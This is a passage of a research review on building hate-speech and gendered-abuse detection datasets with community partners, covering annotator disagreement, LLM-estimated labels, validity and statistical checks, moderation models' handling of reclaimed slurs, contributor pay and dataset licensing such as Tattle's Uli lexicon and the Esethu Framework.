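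The choice of rule, like the choice of threshold, is therefore a decision about what the tool should do, and partners should have a say in it. They should settle it before they see the results, because otherwise someone could keep adjusting the jury until it produced the verdict they wanted.

### When partners disagree

Giving the targeted group more weight doesn't help when the partners who speak for it disagree. It also fails when a post sets two groups against each other, a difficulty Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a post might claim that men of a minority religion are a danger to women. A women's charity could read it as a clumsy warning about violence, while a charity for the minority reads it as incitement.

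Partners may agree about what a post means but want the tool to respond differently. Equally Safe Online's partners, for instance, held different views on whether software should ever reply to an abuser. These partners can share the same labels and use different settings. If partners disagree about the labels, the project can first check for slips, unclear guidelines and missing context, then ask each partner to explain its decision on the posts they still disagree about.

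If annotators still disagree, the project should check how much weight each partner's answers carry. Suppose one charity supplies eight annotators and another supplies two. Two of the eight call a post abusive, as do both annotators from the smaller charity. Pooling the answers gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. Averaging within each charity first gives 25% and 100%, which average to 62.5%. Neither figure is automatically right, because pooling gives the larger charity more influence, while averaging by charity gives each annotator in the smaller one four times the influence of an annotator in the larger one.

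A partner with special knowledge of a subject could also make the final decision on posts about it. For example, a Muslim women's centre might decide how to label pictures of women without their head coverings. Partners could agree on the list of such subjects in advance. For all other posts, they might accept a working compromise, like the "tactical consensus" in Gao and colleagues' workshops, and keep the minority's labels in the dataset.

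Partners may also disagree because neither knows what most of the community thinks. In *First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues propose focus groups and then a larger survey before annotation begins. The survey would show where opinions differ between groups and help researchers choose suitable annotators. The proposal still lacks a full case study, and people who are hiding their identity would be hard to reach with a survey. But even 100 replies about 10 disputed posts could show whether a charity's view is widely shared.

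### Language models as substitute annotators

Asking a language model how a group would react is faster than recruiting more people, and Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fallback to Frontline* that it can work well. They used 120 online comments that at least 50 people from each group under study had rated as toxic or not. They asked models and other people to estimate what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

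The reason is largely statistical. Amin and colleagues break down the expected squared error of an average of *k* answers like this:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is how far the answers are off on average, V is how much they vary, γ is how strongly their errors go in the same direction, and k is the number of people asked. Women chosen at random and answering for themselves have no bias as a sample, and their errors are unrelated, so only V / k remains. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, V is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and four women's answers give an expected squared error of 0.06. A model that is always 25 percentage points off has about the same squared error, 0.25². With 50 women the error falls below 0.005, while the model's stays at about 0.06.

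If the aim is to estimate average opinion in a large group and the budget allows two annotators per post, a model may be the better choice. Models did less well with small or specific groups, and their error grew as the researchers combined characteristics such as race, gender and education. People were significantly better than most models at estimating how non-binary people's reactions to each comment differed from men's. Switching on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse, apparently because it applied a general standard of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

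The study covers toxicity and safety ratings, and crowd workers in the United States labelled the comments directly. Stronger models may reduce the errors, but projects often want something other than average opinion from their partners. A support worker may know that a phrase is a threat when most women have never heard it, and her label is valuable because it differs from the average. A model also can't consent to a definition on a community's behalf, and Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions need the people concerned even if a model would be more accurate.

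Evidence from other settings is thin. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) used language models to help annotate posts from a white supremacist forum, but leaves open whether they could replace annotators with more varied backgrounds. It also matters whose labels a model is compared with. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) treats the majority vote of three graduate students as the correct label. A perfect match with those labels would show that a model could stand in for the students, but not that it could stand in for the people the comments attack.

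A common compromise is to have a model label everything and people check the labels. Munir and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. Partners should therefore give their own answers before they see the model's.

Models seem more useful for deciding which posts partners should see. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predicted ratings to find posts where a community's views are most needed. A project could send partners the posts where the predicted ratings for the targeted group differ most from those for everyone else. It should also send some posts chosen at random, because a model that has learned "asalimiwe" only as a friendly greeting would predict no disagreement about it.

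## Testing whether the dataset and the tool measure the harm

Construct validity is the degree to which labels or scores capture the concept a project set out to measure. It differs from reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. A project can settle its disagreements and train a classifier that reproduces the labels almost perfectly, yet still measure the wrong thing. For example, if partners worry about intimidation but the labels mostly record rudeness, the tool will hide swearing and let through a polite message that mentions where a woman's children go to school.

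In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat annotation much as social scientists treat a questionnaire. A team defines the concept it wants to measure, turns the definition into a label scheme and guide, applies them to each item, and checks whether the results are reliable and valid. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, mostly in law and education. Eight looked through a sample to see whether the labels seemed right, and seven calculated agreement. Some knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

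### Questions a reviewer can ask

The names in the table come from measurement theory. The checks show how a reviewer might apply them to a dataset about gendered abuse.

| Question | Name | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scheme cover the whole harm? | Content validity | Take 50 cases from partners' records and count those that fit no label |
| Do the labels track other signs of the harm? | Convergent validity | Compare them with whether recipients blocked or reported the sender |
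| Do they track things they shouldn't? | Discriminant validity | See whether harmless posts in one dialect get the "abusive" label more often |
| Would other annotators give the same labels? | Inter-rater reliability | Give the guide and some of the posts to a second team |
| Would the same annotator give them again? | Test-retest reliability | Repeat some posts a few weeks later |

Gaps in a dataset's coverage can go unnoticed for years if everyone tests on similar data. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman and Murthy, 2021) presents a Twitter dataset that covers broader forms of hate than earlier collections, many of which included only tweets with known hate words. Existing models were much less accurate on this dataset, because their earlier scores had reflected how well they recognised only part of hate speech.

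A team can also check coverage before anyone labels a post. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues asked people who knew the relevant theories to score every label for clarity, conciseness, practicality and fit with the theory. Partners could similarly spend an hour or two scoring how well each label fits the cases they have handled.

Other signs of harm, such as reports and blocks, are harder to use. Many women never report a threat, and some people block accounts that have merely annoyed them. A weak link between labels and reports would therefore be only weak evidence against the labels, but no link at all would need explaining. It is often impossible to compare datasets because so many lack proper guidelines. In one review of language datasets that Harvey and colleagues cite, a third had no guidelines.

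Researchers very rarely ask annotators to repeat some of their own work, although doing so is cheap. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 report it.

### Why agreement proves little by itself

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and 40 of the abusive posts and 30 of the harmless ones contain a slur. Two tired annotators mark every post with a slur as abusive and the rest as harmless. They agree on all 1,000 posts, so alpha is 1, but they miss 60% of the abuse, and 30 of the 70 posts they mark as abusive are harmless. Annotators who share a background or a badly written guide can also agree on wrong labels, even when they work carefully.

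Low agreement is just as easy to misread. In *Activating the Annotator*, alpha was 0.11 for people who labelled posts in the ordinary way and 0.07 for those who first talked about their own experience. The researchers had written the 30 posts so that people with different backgrounds would read them differently. This made high agreement almost impossible, so the low alphas reflect the choice of posts much more than the annotators.

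Low agreement between individuals can even coexist with a stable average. If one annotator's rating has a reliability of 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* annotators:

reliability of the average = 0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

With nine annotators this comes to about 0.79, so a different nine from the same population would probably produce similar averages. The formula assumes that individual differences largely cancel out, and it does not show whether the annotators fall into two groups that consistently disagree. A stable average can also measure something other than the harm.

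Low agreement sometimes points to a faulty task. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities labelled posts containing slurs that their communities have reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) did not exceed 0.33 on any question. Interviews suggest that much of this disagreement is real. But the researchers gave the annotators no training, some annotators could not tell the two types of reclamation apart, and some posts used one of the words literally, to mean a dog. Better instructions and cleaner data would have removed an unknown share of the disagreement.

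### Broad definitions against repeatable labels

Partners usually want a definition broad enough to cover what they have seen, while researchers want one that different people can apply in the same way. A team can often raise agreement between annotators by measuring less. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Single sentences were hard to label because speakers kept interrupting one another, so the team switched to longer passages to improve agreement. Three remarks about a woman wanting sex then counted as one, although hearing such remarks repeatedly may well affect listeners more.

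Uli's team could have made a similar trade-off by dropping its broad question about gendered abuse, which had the lowest alpha in all three languages. The dataset would have looked more reliable, but it would have lost the attacks on women's religion or politics that activists had asked the tool to catch.

Researchers still have good reasons to want annotators to agree. If two activists label the same message differently, a woman who installs the filter can't predict what it will hide. Nobody can tell whether next year's version is better either, because the score may have changed only because different people did the labelling.

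Partners should decide what a label covers, but researchers can reasonably ask for evidence that annotators can apply it. A project can keep its broad question and add narrow ones about things an annotator can point to, such as whether the post mentions a woman's body or tells her to leave public life. If annotators agree on these but not on the broad question, the team knows that they see the same features but weigh them differently. Harvey and colleagues also recommend an option for items that nobody could label from the information given, which helps the team tell a vague guide from a post that lacks context. If annotators can't reproduce their own answers a month later, the definition needs more work, even if it reflects the partners' experience well.

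### Partners' cases against the wider population

Because support workers mostly see people who asked for help, a dataset built from their cases will contain many long campaigns of abuse by former partners and few of the throwaway insults common in an ordinary feed. A tool's scores on that dataset may therefore not carry over to the feed. Separately, precision falls when harm is rarer.

The obvious correction is a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues employed 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country, to read large random samples of tweets. People who read thousands of harmless posts in a row may stop paying attention, so the team hid four known examples of hateful or other harmful content in every batch of 2,500. A small project could also use random samples and hidden examples, on a smaller scale.

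Partners can fairly object that a random sample of public posts will hardly ever include the cases that matter most to them, and will never include private messages. A tool could score well on such a sample and still miss every threat that sends a woman to a refuge.

Merging partners' cases with a random sample of public posts hides how well the tool performs on each. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the abuse in public posts but 40% of the abuse in partners' cases. With 180 harmful public posts and 20 partners' cases in the test set, overall recall is 0.85. With 100 of each, it is 0.65. The tool is the same in both tests, so the difference comes from how the team mixed its data. Separate scores show whether the tool recognises the severe abuse in partners' cases and how often it gets ordinary posts in the random sample wrong.

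### Over-flagging against the cost to speakers

Some of Uli's future users accepted over-filtering because it would affect only their own screens. On a shared platform, over-filtering harms whoever wrote the post, who often belongs to the community the tool is supposed to protect. People reclaim a slur when they use it among themselves with affection or pride, and a classifier that has learned to react to the word will hide their posts too.

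In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI models and the older Perspective API on the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. By majority vote, the community annotators labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only two models did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the models' instructions. Agreement between the models and the annotators' majority (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post.

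These results somewhat understate how well models can do this task. WildGuard is designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and the general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far behind current ones. The annotators also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any model could match their majority. Even so, a platform that had used WildGuard to screen posts would have blocked every post in the sample that reclaimed a slur.

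A classifier can also work better on posts by some authors than by others. The annotators judged twice whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, once imagining an author from their own community and once imagining an outsider. For posts with the n-word, the gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported averaged 0.42 for an imagined Black author and 0.14 for an outsider. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, cites a similar result for another classifier, Detoxify. On sentences with reclaimed queer slurs, Detoxify's F1 was 0.25 when the speaker belonged to the group and 0.59 when the speaker did not.

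Telling a model that reclaimed slurs are allowed can raise its score without making it better at distinguishing them from attacks. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model's estimated probability of a violation fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. Much of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient towards all posts containing slurs. A charity that looked only at the F1 score might adopt the new wording and let more real attacks through.

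Someone who receives a hundred slurs a day may reasonably care more about blocking them than about missing a stranger's harmless joke, so she should be free to set her own filter as strictly as she likes. When a filter covers a whole platform, the people whose posts it would hide should also have a say in how strict it is.

Whatever the threshold, the project should test the tool separately on harmless posts by community members and publish the share it flags. The public version of *SLAyiNG* contains only examples that annotators judged harmless, so it is useful for this test but can't be used to measure whether a tool finds abuse. Projects that collect harmless posts from partners for training could hold some back for the same test.

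### The same people defining, labelling and judging

Zhang and colleagues report that in ALTO, the partners who chose the search keywords also supplied the annotators, and that the experts who settled disagreements worked closely with the lead researcher. This arrangement is common and in many ways sensible, but if the group has a blind spot, it will affect the training labels, the test labels and the evaluation of the tool.

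Partners might reply that there is nobody else to ask. Few people know both Levantine Arabic and the ways abusers use it, and outside judges can be confident but wrong, like the social-work students in Chicago who missed the meaning of gang signs. If independent checkers don't recognise the harm, their results would mainly reflect their own lack of knowledge.

A second organisation that knows the field but did not help write the annotation scheme could test it on 200 new posts. Its staff would first mark the posts they want the tool to hide, then label all 200 using the guide. Any posts that they want hidden but label harmless under the guide are likely gaps in the definition of harm. If their labels differ from the first organisation's even when they use the guide, the guide probably depends on unwritten knowledge.

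*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes another check, using live Facebook posts from outside the training and test data. People with local knowledge labelled a sample before seeing the model's decisions, so they were less likely to be swayed by them, and then discussed conflicting labels. They found that the model flagged harmless posts containing words typical of hate speech and missed hateful posts that lacked such words.

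### Small datasets against statistical certainty

ALTO has only three Swahili posts with a settled label for threats or incitement of physical violence. Suppose a tool finds two of them. Its recall is 2 / 3, or 0.67, which sounds like a mediocre but usable tool. The exact 95% interval shows how little the figure means. It runs between two values of the true recall, *p*:

- **Lower end:** the recall at which a tool would find two or more of three posts only 2.5% of the time. This means solving 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, which gives about 0.09.
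- **Upper end:** the recall at which it would find two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This means solving 1 − p³ = 0.025, which gives about 0.99.

The result is therefore compatible with the tool missing anywhere from 1% to 90% of threats. Adding more posts narrows this interval only slowly.

| Harmful posts found | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.83 |
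| 200 of 300 | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

Even a tool that finds all three posts could have a true recall as low as 0.29. The calculation assumes that the posts are independent of one another and correctly labelled. If one man sent all three threats in nearly the same words, the test contains closer to one example than three.

Partners have reason to be impatient with a demand for 300 threats before drawing any conclusion, because it means waiting for hundreds of people to receive threats and then asking annotators to read them. Three real cases are enough to show that the harm occurs, and a single miss shows that the tool can fail to detect it, which a developer can act on immediately.

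Three cases are too few to show that one tool is better than another. Even on the 13 Swahili doxxing posts in the ALTO experiments, the best and worst existing models differed by only two posts.

Publishing counts and intervals next to every percentage would prevent most misunderstandings. A project can also merge rare categories for scoring while keeping them separate in the data. The Swahili posts labelled as threats or incitement total 12, which is still few but better than three. Partners can supply more known cases to measure recall, as long as nobody uses those cases to estimate precision, because they would inflate it. Partners who want to compare two tools on a rare harm should agree beforehand how large a difference would persuade them.

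### Whether partners' involvement improves a tool

Waseem (2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from amateur annotators. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), the amateurs were more likely to mislabel posts as racist or sexist. Calling these labels mistakes assumes the activists were right, so the comparison shows that the groups differed but not which was correct. Goyal and colleagues also cite later work in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets associated with White users.

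A better experiment keeps the posts and the type of model the same and changes only who provides the labels. Goyal and colleagues did this with 25,500 online comments. Three groups of American crowd workers each labelled all of them: people who identified as LGBTQ, people who identified as African American, and a control group who identified as neither. The researchers trained one model on each group's labels. The table gives AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

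| Test set | Control group's labels | LGBTQ group's labels | African American group's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ group's labels scored best on two test sets and worst on the third, while the model trained on the African American group's labels did the reverse. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the people who labelled HateCheck and Civil Comments were not specialised groups of this kind, so a model could score lower on those test sets because it had learned a community's view. Chance may also account for some of the differences, since two training runs on the same data can give different scores. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* raises this problem with another study, in which models trained on one group's labels did badly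 on labels from other groups. That study apparently did not repeat its training runs.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Jewish people. Members of the group a post was about and outsiders supplied equal numbers of ratings, and they disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When they disagreed, it was usually because outsiders saw harm where members saw none, although for posts about Asian people, members more often saw harm that outsiders didn't. The researchers then trained the same Llama model on different versions of the labels.

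| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Group members' | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled posts, whoever labelled them. Switching from outsiders' labels to members' labels added 2.9 points, or about 19 of the 669 test posts, and members' labels beat the combined labels by about two posts. Members' ratings also determined the correct answers in the test, which gave the model trained on them an advantage. That is a fair way to score the model if the aim is to match what members think, but it can't show that members' labels are better by some other standard, such as whether recipients come to less harm.

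In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), three attempts to fix a hate speech classifier after annotation failed to restore its accuracy on contested posts. The paper concludes that communities need representation during labelling. This is plausible, but the failure of those fixes isn't evidence that representation would work. In *Activating the Annotator*, recruiting people with relevant experience did not by itself change how harmful they rated the posts, although with 104 participants the study could have missed a small effect.

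None of these comparisons tests the effect of partnership. In the two larger experiments, researchers wrote the questions and chose the posts, and the crowd workers who answered could not add a missing category, reject a data source or argue that the tool should do something else. The field lacks controlled evidence that such involvement makes a tool better.

In a direct test, two teams would get the same raw posts, budget and base model. One team would write its label scheme with partners, and the other would base its scheme on published research. Each would train its model several times. People from the affected community who had worked with neither team would then judge the tools' decisions on new posts, without knowing which tool had made each decision. The test would be expensive, and it would need several pairs of teams because a single pair might differ for reasons unrelated to partnership.

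Until someone does this, the argument for involving partners depends on specific gaps they have found, such as the missing target label in Kenya and the pictures of women without their head coverings that Amina's participants recognised as abuse. No accuracy score could have exposed either gap, because a test built on the old categories would have shared it.

### Trials in use

Few tools get as far as a trial. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, reviewed 48 hate speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020 and found that most researchers had stopped after releasing training data. Only one publication described creating a system with the people it was for. Wong rated 46 of the 48 as failing on accountability, which included participatory design and ethical approval. The ratings relied on published documents, so some projects may have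 involved people without mentioning it.

SOCYTI, a project building a system to detect hate speech and help prevent it, has tried its software with outside partners. *Bringing Our Hate-Speech Detection System to Life*, by Della Vella and Akerkar, describes the project's second usability study, which five people from anti-hate organisations and LGBT advocacy groups attended. They watched a demonstration, then acted as data analysts who had to find and reduce hate speech. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about completing the tasks, the clarity of the charts and general usability, and discussed what they would change. Della Vella and Akerkar call the feedback sharp and constructive but give no figures. The project scheduled a final study for March 2026.

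A session like this can reveal a confusing button or chart, but not whether the software would save a charity any work, because the participants were role-playing someone else's job for an afternoon. The trial of the feminicide alerts was more informative because activists used them in their own work. It showed that the alerts worked poorly for groups recording the deaths of Black and Indigenous women, which the model's accuracy score had not revealed.

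To measure **time saved**, staff could monitor abuse with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, recording their hours and the cases they find. The weeks should be in random order, since an election or a scandal can double the volume of abuse overnight. Someone also has to read a sample of what the tool discarded. If staff spend four hours a week instead of ten but find six cases instead of eight, part of the saving comes from missing people who needed help. The partners should decide whether that is acceptable.

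Harm avoided is much harder to measure than the number of abusive posts a filter hides, because the harm is what abuse does to people, such as making them afraid or driving them offline. A trial could give the filter to half of a group of volunteers immediately and to the rest two months later, and compare how distressed the two groups feel and how freely they post. Anyone in immediate danger should be able to get the filter straight away, even though this makes the two groups less comparable.

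The trial should also look for harm that the filter causes. If it hides a post containing a woman's address, she feels calmer but doesn't know that strangers can find her house. The researchers should therefore count the warnings that users missed, and let each user name a friend or support worker who can see the hidden posts and call her if one is a threat.

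## Paying contributors and governing the dataset

People may use a dataset for years after a few months' trial of the filter built on it, so somebody has to decide what the contributors are owed, who may copy their work and who corrects it as the language changes. Tattle, which makes the Uli plugin, faced these questions while building two datasets. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* covers this work from April to December 2024 and draws on 12 interviews with contributors and staff. The lead researcher also helped Tattle develop its principles on pay and governance, so this is partly an insider's account.

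### Tattle's slur lexicon and Hindi benchmark

The first dataset is the four-language list of more than 650 slurs that grew out of Uli. In April 2024, people from four feminist media organisations met Tattle online for an hour a week. Eight to ten contributors at a time talked in small groups, then added slurs to a shared spreadsheet and described them. They also changed the categories. Some sexual slurs demean sex work as an occupation, so contributors suggested "profession" as an extra label.

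The second dataset is a safety benchmark of about 2,000 Hindi prompts. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that develops AI benchmarks, funded it as a pilot. Twenty-three journalists, social workers, psychologists and others took part in six workshops in September and October 2024, though Tattle's final report on the project, *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), gives the number as 24. The first three workshops dealt with hate and the last three with sex-related crimes, which the contributors had chosen by vote from five options.

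Contributors wrote 852 of the 2,014 prompts in full, or about 42%. Tattle's staff produced the rest, much of it from material that came up in the workshops.

| How the prompt was made | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor wrote it | 359 | 493 |
| Staff wrote it, using contributors' stereotypes for the hate prompts | 223 | 96 |
| Staff filled in a template | 419 | 274 |
| Staff used a language model for the prompt or its template | 0 | 100 |
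| Staff varied the punctuation or symbols | 0 | 50 |

This was a sensible use of contributors' time, since one good template can produce dozens of prompts. But it also makes it harder to decide who owns the prompts. If a group developed a template in conversation and an employee filled it in, several people could reasonably claim them.

### Working within the funder's categories

MLCommons defined "sex-related crimes" as sexual assault, sexual harassment, sex trafficking, prostitution and indecent exposure. Contributors wanted to start from violence and power instead of what the law says. Rape within marriage is not an offence in India, for example, so a strictly legal reading would have excluded it. Tattle asked contributors to write about any act they believed was, or should be, a crime in India.

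Under the funder's standard, factual answers about a crime also counted as safe. Contributors pointed out that Indian law forbids identifying the victim of a sexual crime or revealing the sex of a foetus, so a chatbot could do harm by answering truthfully. Tattle added requests for such facts to the prompts.

Other parts of the framework were harder to adapt. MLCommons sorted prompts into user types based on the skill of the person who might send them, but contributors found it more natural to think as a victim or a perpetrator. Tattle kept the funder's user types and the category name "sex-related crimes". It could widen what went into each category but had little power to change the categories.

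MLCommons reasonably wants fixed categories, because it can't compare results across languages if each team invents its own. Tattle's report recommends letting one prompt belong to several categories. A prompt could then carry the funder's label for comparison and the contributors' label for use in India.

### What Tattle paid

Everyone in the benchmark project received 1,800 rupees (about $20) for a 90-minute workshop, or 1,200 rupees an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Fewer people attended than the budget allowed for, so Tattle shared out the remaining money at the end, which added 932 rupees per workshop. This raised everyone's pay by about half, but too late to affect anyone's decision about whether to join. One former contributor, an author and technology policy consultant, had declined to join because they expected a higher fee.

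Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied and cared more about the project's aims than the money. One, an assistant professor, described the payment as "like a gift or a prize", but recognised that people with less secure incomes might see it differently. The interviews covered only people who had accepted the fee, so they can't show how many others it put off.

For the lexicon, Tattle paid the four organisations instead of the individuals. This suits employees who take part during working hours, but a freelancer or volunteer would depend on the organisation to pass the money on.

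Tattle found that funders considered its approach expensive, and it doubted that anyone would pay for a larger dataset made this way. Contributors' fees were probably only part of the cost. Even if all 23 people had attended all six workshops, the fees would have come to about $4,200, or $2 per prompt. Staff also had to run the sessions, translate the prompts and review each one.

MLCommons had shown Tattle some Hindi prompts from another supplier. The hate prompts had evidently been translated from American English, and several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. The prompts on sexual crimes were more relevant, although their language was stiff. Two thousand such prompts would have met the numerical target but missed much of the abuse that Indian users face.

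### How the form of payment affects the work

The way a project pays can matter as much as the amount. The effects in the table are expected, not measured, because none of the projects described here compared forms of reward on the same posts.

| Reward | Who takes part | How carefully they label |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | People who need the income, if the rate is high enough | Slow reading costs them nothing |
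| Payment per item | People who have to fit the work around other jobs | Fast work pays better |
| Flat fee | People who can risk the work taking longer than planned | Fast work pays better |
| Authorship or named credit | Researchers and public activists, but fewer people who need anonymity | Their reputation gives them a reason to take care |
| Training, counselling or a free tool | Mostly people with another income | Training may help, but the reward doesn't depend on care |

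Uli paid activists by the post so that they could work at their own pace. The drawback is that annotators who take more care earn less per hour. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes paying $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets designed to take at most 15 minutes, which works out to at least $25 an hour. An annotator who spent half an hour on the batch because they looked up unfamiliar slang would earn $12.50 an hour, while one who clicked through it in five minutes would earn $75 an hour.

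A flat fee has the same weakness. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a project on labelling narratives in documents, each annotator received €912.60 for an estimated 50 hours, or about €18.30 an hour. If the documents in the larger of its two tasks had taken six minutes each instead of four, pay would have fallen to about €13.80 an hour. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with more for complex items. This seems right for labelling abuse, because the posts that take longest often most need a partner's knowledge.

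Higher pay does not always make people more careful. Crowd workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average. One worker warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish tasks before others take them. A partner project can avoid this rush by reserving a share of the posts for each annotator.

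Paying people in many countries takes time to organise, and delays are hardest on those who are short of money. Gao and colleagues paid participants $60 for a preparatory meeting and workshop, but some received the money late and the researchers had to advance funds.

Publishing contributors' names can help their careers, but it can also help abusers find them. All of Uli's annotators are named as authors except one who asked to be anonymous, and Tattle's benchmark report lists contributors with short biographies. Naming annotators may also make their labels less anonymous. Arora and colleagues replaced annotators' names with codes in the Uli data, but each language had only five or six annotators, so a colleague who knew their views might guess who gave which answers.

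Tattle also paid for counselling during the benchmark project. Members of the organisation that provided it had taken part in the workshops, so they understood the work. But some contributors may have hesitated to confide in people they knew from the sessions. Support in kind like this also doesn't pay for someone to cover a shift at short-staffed charities such as those in Equally Safe Online.

### Who decides what happens to the data

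Tattle wanted contributors to have a say in who could use the datasets and on what terms. Most of those interviewed considered this outside their expertise and thought Tattle should decide. If they had a preference, it was for platforms to have the data, even for free. One admitted that this was unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". The main exception was a contributor who had previously worked on a dataset as a researcher. She questioned the licence terms and argued for more independence and control.

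Many contributors also had more urgent concerns. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* still treats collective governance as an important goal, but regular meetings about licences would take unpaid time from people who mostly didn't ask for that role. A small paid panel could handle routine requests, and all contributors could vote on major decisions such as selling the data. Contributors should also be able to withdraw the authority they gave Tattle.

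In its newsletter, *Making of Uli* (2023), Tattle said that platforms had weakened their safety teams and that it no longer wanted to give all its data away for every use. It thought platforms should pay because they ought to have developed these resources themselves, and it began looking into how to share any revenue with contributors.

In April 2024 Tattle nevertheless released the expanded slur list openly. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* (2024), safety teams use the datasets behind Uli. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2024), which keeps a register of open technology, names Tattle's company as Uli's owner and lists two open licences, CC BY 4.0 and GPL 3.0. The first lets anyone use the material commercially if they give credit. None of these accounts reports any revenue for contributors. The outcome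 seems close to what most of them preferred, but without the payments Tattle had hoped to share with them.

### Open release, access on request or community control

| | Open licence | Access on request | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can reuse and check the data** | Anyone | People the custodian approves | People who accept the community's terms |
| **Protection against misuse** | Very little | The custodian can refuse a request, but can't easily follow what happens afterwards | The community can set conditions, but has to enforce them |
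| **Work after release** | Little | Somebody must judge each request | Meetings, legal advice and enforcement |
| **Who benefits most** | Often organisations with money and computing power | People with time and contacts | The community, if others accept its terms |

A strong argument for openness is that it lets outsiders check the data. The apparently swapped explanations of Uli's labels were discovered only because the project had published each annotator's answers. Under restricted access, the people best placed to find a mistake may never see the data, and a custodian could refuse access to critics.

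The case for restricting access depends on the dataset. Abusers could use a slur list to learn new insults or to see which spellings a filter already catches, but they probably know most of the words, and the list is of little use unless many tools adopt it. A safety benchmark loses its value more easily, because developers can train a chatbot on the published prompts until it passes without becoming safer in general. It would therefore be reasonable to publish the whole slur list but keep some benchmark prompts secret. For posts about real people, a project could publish the annotation guide and a redacted sample, and give approved researchers access to the rest.

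### The Esethu Framework

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working alternative to these choices, developed for African language data. It mentions an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, but could not release them because no suitable licence would have benefited their creators. If data is restricted until somebody finds fair terms, it may benefit nobody in the meantime.

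Their first dataset under the framework contains ten hours of isiXhosa speech, read aloud by eight paid speakers in South Africa. The licence works as follows:

1. **Research and other non-commercial use is free.** Users must give credit and share any adapted version on the same terms.
2. **Commercial use needs a separate agreement.** Companies pay a fee, which the custodians waive for African ones.
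3. **A definition settles who counts as African.** A company qualifies if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.
4. **The income pays for more data.** The agreement requires the partners to spend all proceeds on new isiXhosa datasets or, if they agree, datasets in other African languages.

The licence is a practical response to the problem that open data mainly helps whoever has the resources to exploit it. However, it shares benefits more clearly than control. The dataset's curators remain its stewards, and the published extracts from the commercial agreement contain no provision for speakers to vote.

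The income is also uncertain. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could increase the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. At the original cost per hour, the first month's revenue would buy about six minutes of speech, and a full year's about 1.6 hours. The projection must depend on something else, such as many more paying customers or much cheaper recording.

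The rule on spending could apply to a slur lexicon. Charities and researchers would use the list free, large platforms would pay, and the money would fund the next round of updates. But a platform could easily copy the list into a private filter, and its makers would struggle to detect this. Platforms could also refuse to pay and not use the list, an outcome most of Tattle's contributors wanted to avoid. Charging for regular updates might work better than charging for the list itself, because platforms would have a reason to keep paying.

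### Keeping the data current

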